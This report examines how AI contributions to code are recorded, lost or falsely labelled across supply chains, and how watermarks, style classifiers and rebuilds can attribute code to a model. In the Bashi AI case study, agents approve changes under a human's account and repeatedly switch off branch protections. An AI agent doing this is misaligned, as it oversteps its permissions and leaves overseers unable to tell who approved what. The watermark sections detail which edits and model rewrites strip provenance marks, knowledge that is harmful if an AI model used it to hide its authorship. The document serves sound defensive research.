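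Disclosure of AI use was still rare in some projects in 2026. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) reports a search of commit labels and pull request text in 11 quantum computing projects and eight other scientific projects. The median quantum project disclosed AI use in 0.43% of the year's pull requests, compared with 4.56% in the median project of the other group. All eight of the other projects ask contributors to disclose AI use, but only three of the quantum projects do, which may explain part of the difference. A project's rate can also depend mostly on one person. In one project, half of the commits in 2026 had a disclosure, and one maintainer made 1,107 of those 1,145 commits.

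How often developers credit AI also varies widely by tool. Kraishan (2025), in *The AI Attribution Paradox*, collected 14,300 commits from 2023 to 2025 by searching GitHub for the names of AI tools and phrases such as "AI generated". Developers explicitly credited the tool in 80.5% of the commits that mentioned Claude, but in only 9.0% of those that mentioned Copilot. The paper also reports AI use in 95.2% of all the commits collected, but this doesn't measure how common AI use is, because the search looked for commits that mentioned AI.

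Claude's high rate probably comes from automatic labelling. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) describes 7.8 million commits with a Claude label, made over 13 months by about 185,000 people. These labels include a model identifier such as "claude-opus-4", so they can be more informative than the agent's name alone. According to the paper, Claude Code labels every commit it produces, but Manji's unlabelled sessions show that this isn't always true.

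### Pull requests and commits give different pictures

The largest collection of agents' pull requests is AIDev. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) describes its first release, which had 456,535 pull requests. In *AIDev* (2026), Li, Zhang and Hassan expanded it to 932,791 pull requests by five agents in 116,211 repositories. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), AIDev identifies agents by their bot accounts, the labels their platforms add to pull requests, and commit metadata.

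Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, compared AIDev with their own search for agents' commits in an archive of more than 180 million repositories:

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in the archive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

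The two columns count different things and cover slightly different periods, but timing alone can't explain differences this large. Codex looks dominant in one column and almost absent from the other. Khosravani and Mockus explain that Codex's work usually reaches a project through squashed pull requests, which remove its label, while Claude Code commits directly. For the period AIDev covers, its pull requests miss 79% of the repositories where commits show Claude Code use.

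An auditor who checked only the author field would miss nearly all Claude Code commits. Claude's own account appeared as the author of 28,154 of the 850,157 commits counted, or 3.3%, and most of the others named Claude only in the commit message. The 850,157 total is a minimum.

### Why AI use goes unrecorded

Code that a developer pastes from a chat window leaves no trace unless she mentions it. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) examined 23,065 commits by students in three years of a prototyping course and found no AI co-author labels. Students who acknowledged AI did so in ordinary sentences, for example in a project's README file. The study doesn't show how many students used chatbots, but regular use of an agent like Claude Code would probably have left at least a few labels.

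Line completion is just as hard to detect. Bock, Mockus and Vasilescu point out in *The Ground Is Shifting* (2026) that when a developer accepts the editor's suggestion for the next few words or lines, the commit looks the same as if she had typed them. In data from December 2024, Khosravani and Mockus found instruction files for Copilot in 92,276 projects, but traces of it in fewer than 0.5% of commits. They found Cursor instruction files in 28,909 projects, but no commits traceable to Cursor. An instruction file doesn't prove that anyone used the tool, but so few traces suggest that most of the use went unrecorded.

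Some projects tell their agents not to add AI labels. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) examined the files in which projects give agents standing instructions. Among projects with rules for commit messages, 7.4% prohibit AI attribution and 3.5% require it. For pull request descriptions, more projects require disclosure (nearly 6%) than prohibit it (1.9%). However, like the kernel's cover letters, these descriptions aren't included when someone copies the code.

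Developers may also leave out AI labels to avoid attention. Kraishan found that commits that explicitly credited AI received 23% more questions and 21% more comments, although the comments were no more negative in tone. Many projects ask for disclosure, but *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) says it is unclear whether contributors comply.

Labels can also disappear when a project squashes a pull request, combining its commits into one. A label then survives only if a person or program copies it into the new commit message. Bock and colleagues looked at 341,397 public projects with more than 1,000 commits each and found at least one squashed pull request in 39% of them in 2025, up from 18% in 2016. In eight well-known projects that squash at least some of their pull requests, between 35% and 65% of all merged pull requests contained more than one commit. The developer's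 name can be lost too. The study of 7.8 million Claude commits discarded 1.6 million because they had no GitHub username, and most of these came from bots or squashes.

A label that names one model is also incomplete when several models worked on a change. At Bashi AI, one agent session could write a change, another review it and a third merge it. These were all Claude Code sessions, and most used Manji's account. If the three sessions had run models from three different companies, a label for the model that wrote the code would have left out the other two.

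Finally, a supplier can keep good records and pass none of them on. A buyer who receives only the finished program can't tell this supplier from one that recorded nothing.

### Losses across three tiers of suppliers

These losses can add up quickly in a supply chain. Suppose a buyer's main contractor uses a supplier, which in turn has a supplier of its own. Each company records 80% of the AI use it ought to record, which includes both its own use and whatever the company below has reported to it. It then passes its records on intact. The buyer learns about:

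- 80% of the main contractor's AI use
- 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the second company's
- 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of the third company's

About half of the third company's AI use therefore never reaches the buyer's records. The calculation assumes that all three companies miss the same share, that a record is equally likely to get lost at each step, and that nobody recovers lost records. If the two upper companies forwarded the third company's records without re-entering them, the buyer's records would cover 80% of the third company's AI use. If either forwarded nothing, the buyer would learn nothing about that use.

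The 80% figure is an illustration and may be too high. At Bashi AI's rate of 35%, about 4% of the third company's use would reach the buyer. For 90% to reach the buyer, each company would have to record nearly 97%. Forwarding the original records, instead of asking each company to summarise what it received, would therefore help more than modestly improving each company's record-keeping.

### Labels on work that AI didn't do

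Tools can also credit AI with work it didn't do. In early 2026, Microsoft's code editor VS Code introduced a setting that adds a "Co-authored-by" label to commits containing AI-generated code. The setting was off by default, according to VS Code's *February 2026 (version 1.110)* (2026). Users could turn it on for code from Copilot's chat and agent modes, or for all AI-generated code, including line completions. It worked only for commits made inside the editor.

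Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* reports that a change on 16 April made the broadest option of VS Code's co-author setting the default. VS Code then named Copilot as a co-author of commits it hadn't helped with, even for people who had disabled the editor's AI features. Dmitriy Vasyura, who had approved the change, apologised for turning the setting on without enough testing, and the default is now off again. One developer complained that a false label could make them appear to have used an AI tool their employer hadn't approved. A Copilot label on a commit made in VS Code while that default was in place is therefore weak evidence that Copilot contributed, unless something else supports it.

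Even a correct label can make AI's contribution look larger than it was. Under the broadest option, accepting a single completion adds Copilot's name to a commit, even if the developer typed hundreds of lines herself.

Searching for labels also produces false matches. Khosravani and Mockus checked 495 of their results by hand. In the data up to October 2025, 75% of matches in commit messages and 79% of matches based on a pattern in the author's name were correct. Some of the wrong matches were people called Claude. In the data up to April 2026, the figures were about 91% and 87%. Matches based on an agent's own account were all correct. Anyone who makes a commit can set its author field and labels to any value, so these are unproven claims when the commit is unsigned.

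### Approvals that may not be a person's

Records of human decisions can be misleading too. From 3 October, Bashi AI required someone other than the author to approve each change before it entered the main copy of the code. All 263 merges that Manji checked met this rule, but for 71 of them (27%), an agent session had submitted the only valid approval, using Manji's account. Sometimes the agent was passing on Manji's decision, and sometimes he had left the decision to the agent. He kept no record of which, and GitHub shows all 71 as ordinary approvals by him. For 57 of the 71, a marker shows that an agent had also helped to prepare the change, so agents may have both prepared and approved it, even though GitHub's record shows one person checking another's work.

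Automatic records can also be incomplete or false. One engineer approved two pull requests on condition that somebody made a fix, but GitHub recorded the approvals without the condition, and both changes were merged without the fix. In another case, a script that merged pull requests recorded four of them as having passed their tests, but three had failed, and no test run for the fourth had started before the merge.

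### What better records can fix

Khval and colleagues argue that tools should record AI use automatically, because people under-report it to make a good impression. The difference between Claude's and Copilot's rates supports this argument. With automatic recording, developers don't have to remember to report AI use, and the record can include details they may not know, such as the model version. But it doesn't cover code from outside the tool, and a label can still be lost when commits are squashed. The VS Code case also shows that a faulty default can create false records for many people at once. A tool that records only the lines it inserted would be less likely to create false records than one that labels the whole commit.

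Signing protects a record from later changes, but it can't supply a record that nobody made, and it doesn't help much when people and agents share an account. If Manji's agents had used his signing key, their approvals would have had valid signatures, and nobody could have told who made the decision. He therefore recommends giving agents their own accounts and having people approve changes through a channel that agents can't use. On GitHub, an account that can open pull requests can also submit reviews, so even with separate accounts, the project has to specify which people's approvals count. It also has to deny agents access to the settings that enforce this rule, because agents at Bashi AI had repeatedly switched those protections off and on.

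A company can go further by sending all its staff's requests to AI models through a gateway, a server that forwards and logs each request. The log can include the user, model, prompt and answer. It would cover chat windows and line completions as well as agents, and would show when several models worked on the same task. The company could also compare its labels with the log, separate evidence that most researchers lack, to check how much AI use the labels miss.

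A gateway logs only the requests that pass through it. An employee can bypass it by using a chatbot on her own phone or running an open-weight model on her laptop. Some coding agents run on their makers' servers, so their calls may not pass through the customer's gateway. The log also doesn't show which of a model's suggestions ended up in the product. To find that out, the company has to match the model's answers to later commits, which gets harder as developers edit the code.

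Manji's session logs give some idea of how well this could work. He used them to link agents to 96% of the unlabelled pull requests he could check, a large improvement on the labels. But he couldn't tell from them how much of each change an agent had written or who had decided to accept it. The logs came only from his own computer, and because Claude Code deletes its logs after about 30 days, they didn't cover the first eight weeks of the project. A company gateway could keep its logs for longer, but they would contain confidential prompts and code, so a supplier is unlikely to give a buyer the full logs. The buyer would more likely get a summary and have to trust the supplier to have made it honestly.

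## How well a model can be identified from code after editing

When a supplier's records are missing or unreliable, a buyer who has the source code can still search it for a watermark or for signs of a particular model's style. But code rarely reaches a buyer exactly as a model wrote it. Developers rename variables, delete comments, rewrite whole functions and run code formatters, often using a second model for some of this work.

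### Watermarks after ordinary edits

Whether a watermark survives an edit depends on where in the code it is. Choi and colleagues hide a model's name in the style of variable names and in the choice between equivalent forms of an expression. Changes to spacing, blank lines and comments therefore can't affect the watermark, but renaming a variable may destroy two bits of it.

The shortest files tested averaged 42 lines and 12 variables. After four renames, the detector still recovered the right name from 98.4% of these files, but after eight it did so from only 1.6%. In the longest files, which averaged 463 lines, it succeeded 99.6% of the time after eight renames. A long file contains several copies of each bit, so the detector can recover the bit when undamaged copies outnumber damaged ones. When a random tenth of the places that held the mark were altered, the detector recovered the name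 from 94.1% of the longest files and 9.8% of the shortest.

Adding check bits helps against some edits and hurts against others. In files of about 94 lines, going from 8 check bits to 32 raised the success rate after eight renames from 59.6% to 97.6%, but lowered it from 70.4% to 29.9% when someone reordered the terms in expressions such as a + b, because the longer message leaves fewer copies of each bit. A provider therefore has to guess which edits its users will make.

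Choi and colleagues ran the same tests on two earlier marks. SrcMarker, which uses a neural network to hide four bits in code, was read correctly in 89.8% of unedited short files but in 24.5% after two renames. It survived most changes to expressions better than their own mark did. After terms were reordered, it was read correctly in 83.8% of the short files, compared with 41.6% for theirs. The team had to build its own Python version of SrcMarker, so the original might do better. ACW marks code by applying a fixed set of tidying rules, and a single kind of edit reduced its detection rate to zero.

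Green-list marks, which make a model favour certain tokens as it writes, usually fade more gradually. In the earlier example, a 200-token text had 140 green tokens and a z-score of 5.7. If a developer replaces 50 of the tokens and half of the new ones are green, the text has about 105 + 25 = 130 green tokens, and z falls to 4.2, just above the usual threshold of 4. If she replaces 100 tokens, about 120 are green and z is 2.8. A text edited that heavily would have to be 400 tokens long to reach the threshold. The real loss can be larger, because each token determines the green list for the next one, so changing one token can also remove the mark from the token after it.

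STONE, a green-list method, had a low detection rate even before the code was edited. At a false positive rate of 1%, the rate fell only from 42.8% to 39.5% after eight renames.

Deleting comments and explanations can reduce detection more than renaming does, as it did with SWEET. Lin and colleagues found the same with EWD, a method that gives unpredictable tokens more weight in the test. Its detection rate fell from 87.2% to 20.7% when they left only the code.

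### Rewriting by another model

A developer may ask a second model to clean up code for ordinary reasons. Choi and colleagues had five models refactor 250 marked files, or reorganise the code without changing what it does. Their detector recovered the original name from none of the files that GPT-4.1 rewrote and from 0.4% to 1.6% of those rewritten by three other capable models. The rate was 32.8% for the older GPT-3.5, which often left some variables or expressions unchanged.

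There is also a proof that this kind of mark can't survive if the rewriting model's output depends only on what the program does. The proof is sound, but its condition is stricter than what happens in ordinary refactoring, where a model reads the old code and may keep parts of it.

*RoCoMark* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program designed to take advantage of this. It marks finished code through variable names and the choice of forms, such as different kinds of loop, and trains on rewritten copies to learn which of these choices tend to survive. In one example, a model renamed nearly everything in a short function but kept the loop, and the detector recovered the whole mark.

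After a program renamed half the variables, the detector still scored marked code above unmarked code about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rewrote the code, that rate averaged 74.2%. After one of the five, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, rewrote the code, the detector found 46% of the marked programs and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the unmarked ones. SrcMarker found 36% of the same marked programs, and RoSeMary, a similar neural method, found 41%.

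This is real progress, but Zhang and colleagues' mark holds only four bits, compared with 24 for Choi and colleagues' mark. Zhang and colleagues also trained their mark on rewrites by MiMo, so that result may overstate how well the mark survives rewriting. Detection also depends on how thoroughly the second model rewrites the code. When that model was asked for the broadest changes, the detector for an early version of the mark scored marked code above unmarked code only about 61% of the time.

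*SWaRL* trains the coding model itself, rewarding it for code that passes its tests and that a detector can recognise. On one standard set of short Python problems, the detector ranked marked code above unmarked code 90.4% of the time before refactoring, and 81.9% or 88.4% afterwards, depending on which model did the refactoring. The figure for SWEET fell from 89.8% to 78.7% or 74.7%. On a second set, SWEET stayed slightly ahead of SWaRL after refactoring. The two refactoring models were small, with about 3 and 7 billion parameters, so this was an easier test than the one Choi and colleagues ran. All the samples were single functions, and nobody has yet tested the method on a whole repository.

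These results come from researchers who were trying to make watermarks durable. Lin and colleagues note that research on defeating code watermarks has found existing methods generally vulnerable.

### How attribution classifiers work

An attribution classifier looks for habits that a model has anyway, so it doesn't need the model's developer to add a mark. It can use many features of the code:

| Feature | Examples |
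|---|---|
| Naming | Length of variable names, num_val or numVal |
| Comments | How many there are, how they are worded and where they go |
| Layout | Tabs or spaces, position of brackets, blank lines |
| Syntax tree | Which kinds of statement appear inside which others, and how deeply |
| Flow | Choice of loops, how values pass from one variable to another |

A syntax tree is a diagram of a program's grammatical structure. Renaming a variable changes a label in the tree but not the tree's shape, and reformatting usually changes neither.

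Researchers train a classifier in four steps:

1. They give the same programming tasks to every model on a list, and label each program with the model that wrote it.
2. They discard programs with errors and, in some studies, exact duplicates.
3. They turn each program into numbers. They can measure features like those in the table, or use an encoder, a neural network that reads the code and learns for itself which patterns are useful.
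4. They adjust the classifier until it gets most of the labels right, then test it on programs they held back.

### Experiments with C, JavaScript and Stack Overflow

In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which model had written a given C program. They wrote 300 templates, such as a request to sort an array of a given size, and filled in the details to make 4,000 tasks. Eight models each completed every task, producing 32,000 programs that compiled. The team trained on 80% of the programs and tested on the rest.

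The study's best classifier was an encoder that read only the first 512 tokens of each program. It distinguished GPT-4.1 from the closely related GPT-4o with 97.6% accuracy, and identified which of five models from different companies had written a program with 95.4% accuracy. A much simpler method, which combines hundreds of small decision trees, reached 90.8% after less than a minute of training.

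Comments were the strongest clue. Removing them cut one encoder's accuracy on the five models from 92.7% to 85.5%. A developer who deletes a model's comments, or tells it not to write any, therefore removes some of the best evidence, even if they aren't trying to hide anything. In the two-model test, measures of program structure hardly changed the simpler methods' results.

The test programs also resembled the training programs. Each model was given about 13 versions of each template, and Bisztray and colleagues don't mention keeping whole templates out of training. A classifier may therefore have learned how GPT-4.1 sorts an array, say, as well as how it writes in general. They also tried new tasks outside the templates, and the classifier identified GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with 99% and 100% confidence, which is encouraging but doesn't show how often it would be wrong on such tasks.

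Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, used more models and longer tasks, such as building a service that shortens web addresses. Twenty models each wrote ten versions of 250 programs, for a total of 50,000. The team also transformed the code in several ways. "Mangled" code has systematically shortened names. For the "deobfuscated" version, one program scrambled the code and another partly restored it. The accuracy of the team's main classifier was:

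| Candidates | Original code | Mangled code | Deobfuscated code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 GPT models | 95.8% | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| 10 models | 93.6% | 89.7% | 89.8% |
| 20 models | 86.0% | 83.6% | 79.9% |

The paper's summary reports 88.5% accuracy for 20 models, but the best classifier in the detailed results reached 86.8%. Both figures are far above the 5% expected from guessing.

The results for mangled code are good evidence that models differ in more than their choice of names. When Tihanyi and colleagues compared how values move through programs, two programs by GPT-4o typically had a similarity of 0.46, while one by GPT-4o and one by GPT-5 had a similarity of 0.11. However, they report separate training times for each version of the code, which suggests that they trained a new classifier for each. If so, the one tested on mangled code had already seen thousands of mangled programs. A buyer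 usually doesn't know how a supplier has changed the code, so she can't train a classifier on code changed in the same way.

They also tested one of their classifiers on 500 programs for entirely new tasks, and its accuracy fell by only one or two percentage points. This is better evidence than the small check in the C study, though the test covered only OpenAI's models.

Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, compared code written by people with code written by models. The study used 117 samples from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and 411 from nine open-weight models, covering 31 security-related tasks such as storing passwords. A classifier using a few simple features told the two groups apart with 93% accuracy. Labeling every sample as a model's work would have been 78% accurate.

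The best clues were the length of the sample, whether it contained functions and how many libraries it imported. This makes it doubtful that the classifier learned to recognise human authors. A person answering a question often posts only the lines that matter, while Rashidi asked the models for a complete solution, so the classifier may have been separating fragments from finished programs. At least eight of the tasks had no human samples, and what the classifier learned in one programming language didn't always work in another.

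Rashidi's classifier picked the correct model out of seven for 48% of samples, compared with 17% for always choosing the most common model. It most often confused models from the same family. The amount of data probably explains much of the gap between this and the 95% in the C study. Most of Rashidi's models contributed about 60 samples each, while Bisztray and colleagues had 4,000 per model and found that about 2,000 would have been enough.

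### From test programs to real repositories

In the C and JavaScript studies, a single model wrote each program in full from one request. A coding agent more often edits a small part of an existing file. It tends to copy the naming and layout of the surrounding code, and many projects run a formatter that standardizes spacing. A short edit may therefore contain little of the model's own style.

The classifiers can also only choose among the models they were trained on, so they will attribute a program by any other model to one of those. They would do the same with a handwritten file, since neither of these two studies included code by people. Both teams acknowledge the problem of unfamiliar models and leave it for later work. A classifier for real repositories would need a "none of these" option, and its developers would have to measure how often it used that option correctly.

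The list of models has to be updated continually. GPT-5.5, which Zhang and colleagues used for rewriting, is newer than any OpenAI model in either study. Bisztray and colleagues spent about $350 generating their 32,000 programs, so 2,000 samples from a similar model would cost roughly $20. Getting access to a model is harder. Much of the Rust code in Bun came from a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, which outsiders could not have sampled at the time. Old classifiers also have to stay in use, since a product may contain code from models that their developers have withdrawn. These studies did not test whether a model's style changes when its developer updates it.

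Mixed authorship is an even greater difficulty, because these classifiers assign one label to a whole program. If Claude writes 26 lines and a developer rewrites five, no single label is correct. Bisztray and colleagues cite CodeMirage, which tests how well detectors separate human from AI code in ten programming languages. The score, which combines missed AI code with false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.95 for unaltered code to 0.65 after one model had paraphrased another's code.

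Code can reflect the habits of more than one author even when a model wrote nearly every line, as in Claude's port of Bun. The port kept the structure of the original Zig code, so a classifier that relies on how values flow through a program might detect the developers' habits, while one that relies on comments might detect Claude's. Nobody has tested either kind of classifier on the port.

The published accuracies are therefore evidence that models have recognisable styles, but they are probably an upper limit on how accurately a buyer could identify the model behind ordinary commercial code.

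### How often a match is right

Even if a classifier were as accurate on a supplier's code as in these experiments, its matches could still be mostly wrong. What matters to a buyer is the share of flagged files that really come from the model she is looking for:

share of flags that are right = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of all files that come from the model, c is the share of those files that the classifier catches, and f is its false positive rate. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of the model's files and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In a set of 1,000 files, the results would be:

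| Files from the model | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |

The classifier is equally good in all three rows, but its flags are less likely to be correct when the model's files are rarer, as in the watermark example from Phan and colleagues. This is a serious problem for enforcing a ban, because a supplier that tries to comply should have few or no files from the banned model. If it has none, the classifier will still flag about 50 of its 1,000 files.

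A watermark with a threshold of z = 4 has a much lower false positive rate, about three in 100,000 in theory. A buyer who checked 1,000 unmarked files would have roughly a 3% chance of seeing even one false match. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 files have the mark and that the detector finds only 35% of them, about what Lin and colleagues achieved on code without explanations. It would find only three or four of the marked files, but about 99% of its matches would be correct.

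Editing removes some of the green tokens that a watermark detector counts, so the detector misses more marked files, but editing does little to make unmarked files match. With an attribution classifier, editing can also cause false matches. It can make one model's code look more like another's, and a classifier that must choose from a list of models will then name the wrong one.

The rate of three in 100,000 holds only if the detector works as the theory assumes. When Choi and colleagues tested STONE, they found errors in its published software. One setting gave every position the same green list, which raised the z-scores of unmarked code, so a buyer who trusted the formula would have seen more false matches than expected. Some watermarks also have higher false-match rates. If 100 of the 1,000 files had Zhang and colleagues' mark and MiMo had rewritten them, the detector for that mark would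 find about 46 of them and wrongly flag about 42 unmarked files, so about half of its matches would be right.

A classifier's owner could also require stronger evidence before flagging a file, but Bisztray and Tihanyi's teams report overall accuracy, not how many files a classifier would still catch with very few false positives. Measuring a false positive rate of three in 100,000 would take hundreds of thousands of files that certainly didn't come from the model.

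Weak evidence about single files can add up to strong evidence about a collection. Phan and colleagues recommend reporting results for files and collections separately. With a false positive rate of 5%, a supplier with 1,000 files, none of them from the model, should have about 50 flagged, give or take seven. If 100 of the files came from the model, about 140 should be flagged, which chance can't plausibly explain. The buyer could then be fairly sure that the supplier had used the model, without knowing which of the 140 flagged files the model wrote. If only ten came from the model, about 59 should be flagged, which is too close to 50 to be more than weak evidence.

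This reasoning assumes that the classifier makes its mistakes independently and that its false positive rate is the same for this supplier as for everyone else. Neither assumption is safe, because files from one company share a style. If that style resembles the model's, the classifier could wrongly flag 14% of the files, which would give the supplier 140 flags even if it had never used the model. To rule this out, the buyer would need code that the company wrote before the model existed.

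A classifier's match is therefore a good enough reason to ask a supplier for its session logs or commit history, but not to accuse it of breaking a ban. A match with a properly tested watermark is much stronger evidence, but none of the studies found a commercial coding model that adds one.

### Matching code to training data

Some researchers use "provenance tracking" for a different task, finding the existing code that a model may have copied. Models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data, occasionally word for word. A company that ships copied code may violate the original's licence, even if it knows which model produced the code.

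Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, built a search tool for this purpose. An older method called Winnowing, which teachers use to detect plagiarism, already works well for small collections. It removes spaces and comments, computes a number from every run of five characters, and keeps a selection of these numbers as a fingerprint. Two programs that share a long enough passage will share part of their fingerprints. But the search takes longer as the collection grows, and the training data for a coding model can contain billions of files.

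Gurioli and colleagues therefore search in two stages. An encoder first turns the fragment into a list of 1,024 numbers, and a database finds the 100 stored programs with the most similar lists. This stage slows down very little as the collection grows. Winnowing then ranks those 100 programs by how closely they match the fragment.

The tool was trained and tested on 10 million pieces of code from The Stack v2, the public collection used to train the coding model StarCoder2. In one test, it searched 100,000 pieces for the source of code fragments in which some names had been replaced by random ones. It ranked the right source about as well as Winnowing alone for fragments of 30 tokens, and better, by up to 5.4%, for fragments of 60 tokens or more. Many of its other results were also very similar to the right source, as judged by a language model.

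The team cut its test fragments from the collection so that it knew the right answer for each one. The results show how well the tool finds a copied passage with changed names, but not how often models copy or how the tool performs on their actual output. The study also leaves out code that a model has restructured, because such code may draw on many sources at once.

A match with a public file doesn't identify the model either, because several models may have trained on that file and a person could also have copied it. The tool can find a likely original, along with its author and licence, which would help a developer who has to certify that she may submit the code. Doing this for a particular model requires searchable access to its training data, which Gurioli and colleagues make a condition of their method.

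## Whether the trail survives compilation and chip design

The watermark detectors and most of the classifiers described so far need source code, but many customers receive only a compiled program or a finished chip. A compiler translates source code into processor instructions and discards most of what the processor doesn't need. A chip design goes through several such translations before a factory makes the chip.

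### What a compiler removes

A compiler discards comments and spacing. It usually drops the names of variables inside functions, because the processor finds values by their location. Commit labels and Agent Trace records never reach the compiler, since they aren't part of the code.

Compilers also reorganise what remains. *Does Coding Style Really Survive Compilation?* (Ali, Bilgis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that counts down from 3 to 1. For an even count it adds twice the count to a number, and for an odd count it subtracts 1. The compiler copies the function into the place that calls it, replaces the loop with three copies of its body, and works out in advance which counts are even. This leaves only three steps: subtract 1, add 4, subtract 1. The function, the loop and the test for even numbers are gone, along with anything they revealed about the programmer's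 habits.

Compilation would remove most software watermarks in the same way. A watermark in the style of variable names is lost when the names are removed, and a green-list detector has no tokens left to count.

Some clues survive compilation, such as the messages a program displays and the names of functions that other programs call. Common C compilers also store the names of source files, even when the developer hasn't asked for debugging information. The Rust file names that Willison found in Claude Code are a similar trace.

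Compilers can produce debugging files that connect compiled instructions to source files and line numbers, and companies often save these files to investigate crashes. A supplier could use one to trace a faulty instruction to a line of code, and then find that line in the contribution record. The customer usually has neither the debugging file nor the contribution record.

### Rebuilding a program to check its source

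A customer who has the source code can rebuild a program to check that it came from that code. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can produce a bit-for-bit identical copy. The customer installs the same versions of the compiler and libraries, follows the instructions, and compares the hash of her copy with that of the program she received. Even a small difference, such as the build time stored in the file, makes the hashes differ.

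A reproducible build lets a customer rebuild a program from its source, or ask someone independent to do it, and compare the result with the copy she received. If they match, any contribution records for that source also apply to the program. An SLSA attestation also links a program to its source, but the customer has to trust the service that signed it.

Debian, a widely used version of Linux, shows that reproducing builds can work on a large scale. It used to test packages by building each one twice under different conditions. Reproducible Builds (2026) reports that Debian now tests whether it can reproduce the files it ships. This is a better test because two matching trial builds don't show that the published file came from the same source.

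In May, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that new packages that fail the reproducibility test can no longer enter "testing", the staging area for the next stable release. The same applies to packages already there that stop being reproducible. The team said in a follow-up message that it would allow some exceptions. Borisov's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reported that more than 98% of builds were reproducible at the time on every type of processor that Debian tested.

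To rebuild the invoicing program compiled with Bun, the customer would need the firm's source code and the exact version of Bun. If her rebuild matched the firm's program, that would confirm the version, and she could then use the Bun team's public account to trace that version to Claude. But a firm that sells closed software is unlikely to give her its source code. It could instead let an independent inspector do the rebuild under a confidentiality agreement.

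Rebuilding a program can't show who or what wrote its source code, because generated code compiles just as consistently as handwritten code. Linking the code to a model still requires a record or inference.

### Looking for style in compiled code

Without the source code, a customer can only look for an author's style in the compiled program. Researchers first tried this with human programmers. In *When Coding Style Survives Compilation*, Caliskan, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2015) used entries to Google's programming contest, Code Jam. They converted the compiled programs back into approximate source code and trained a classifier on the result. The classifier picked the right author out of 100 with up to 96% accuracy, and out of 600 with 83%.

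Ali and colleagues repeated the experiment ten years later with the same tools and a similar set of contest entries. Their accuracy for 100 authors was only 63%, still far above the 1% expected from guessing, but part of that accuracy came from a mistake in the method. One of the tools treated everything in the file as instructions, including stored text and tables of names. Of the 33 most useful features from this tool, 29 were errors of this kind. When the team limited the tool to real instructions, accuracy for 20 authors fell from 82% to 68%. In a separate test on "stripped" programs, which have no table of names, accuracy was about 57%.

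The nearest equivalent for AI-written code is *GoCoMA* (Choudhury, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), which used the 32,000 C programs that Bisztray and colleagues had collected from eight models. It compiled each program and turned the compiled file into an image, with every three bytes setting the colour of one pixel. An image-recognition network then identified the right model for 71.5% of the programs, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Classifiers that read the source code reached about 94%, and combining the source code with the images raised this to 98.9%.

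Some of a model's style does survive compilation, but this finding is less useful than it seems to a customer with a finished product. Choudhury and colleagues used object files, which a compiler produces before another program joins them to libraries. These files normally still contain function names and the text of messages, so the network may have relied partly on the kind of leftover that misled the earlier research. A finished program may also combine code from several models and many people. Choudhury and colleagues warn that a different compiler or settings could change the results, and they didn't test edited or disguised code.

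They also tested a second collection, which mixes human and AI code in C++, Java and Python. Accuracy from the compiled files was 71.0%, but that figure may partly reflect the source code, because the team used a cleaned-up version of the source when a sample didn't compile.

JavaScript programs often reach users as compressed source code rather than machine code, which makes them easier to attribute. Tihanyi and colleagues could still identify which model wrote a program with good accuracy after systematically shortening the names in its code.

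### Where AI enters chip design

A digital chip starts as a specification, which describes what the chip should do and how fast it must run. Engineers turn it into RTL (register-transfer level) code, usually in Verilog. This code describes how data moves between the chip's storage cells on each clock cycle. A synthesis program translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Other programs produce the layout by placing the gates, building the network that carries the clock signal, and routing the wires. Finally, a factory uses the layout to make masks, the patterned plates for printing the chip onto silicon layer by layer.

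Design software companies now offer AI agents for most of these stages:

| Stage | What it produces | What the companies' AI agents do |
|---|---|---|
| RTL design | Verilog code | Write code from a specification, revise older code |
| Verification | Tests and bug reports | Test the design and look for the causes of failures |
| Synthesis and layout | A netlist, then a physical plan | Improve speed, power use and area, and lay out analog circuits |
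| Preparation for manufacture | Mask patterns | Help to generate the patterns |

Cadence announced its agent for writing RTL in September, according to Design & Reuse's *Cadence Expands ChipStack AI Super Agent*. Honda is evaluating the agent for car chips, and Cadence planned to give selected customers access in the fourth quarter of 2026. In early trials, the agent's designs took up 24% less area on average and used 18% less power than RTL from a general-purpose model alone. Cadence also says all the agent's RTL worked correctly. These figures are Cadence's own, and they don't compare the agent with human engineers.

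The same agent can update old RTL to meet new requirements, so a block that people wrote years ago may contain a model's changes. Software has the same problem of mixed authorship.

Synopsys, Cadence's main competitor, has agents for later stages, including layout and masks. Design & Reuse's *Synopsys Powers Autonomous Engineering* reports that customers can use them with models from Synopsys, its partners or other companies. Saying that engineers designed a chip with Synopsys's agents would therefore not identify the model, just as "Claude Code" in a commit message doesn't identify the version. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) reports that Synopsys expects to make the platform generally available by the end of 2026. *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* (Uko, 2026) reports that the two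 companies are also working on a specialised model that will operate chip design tools.

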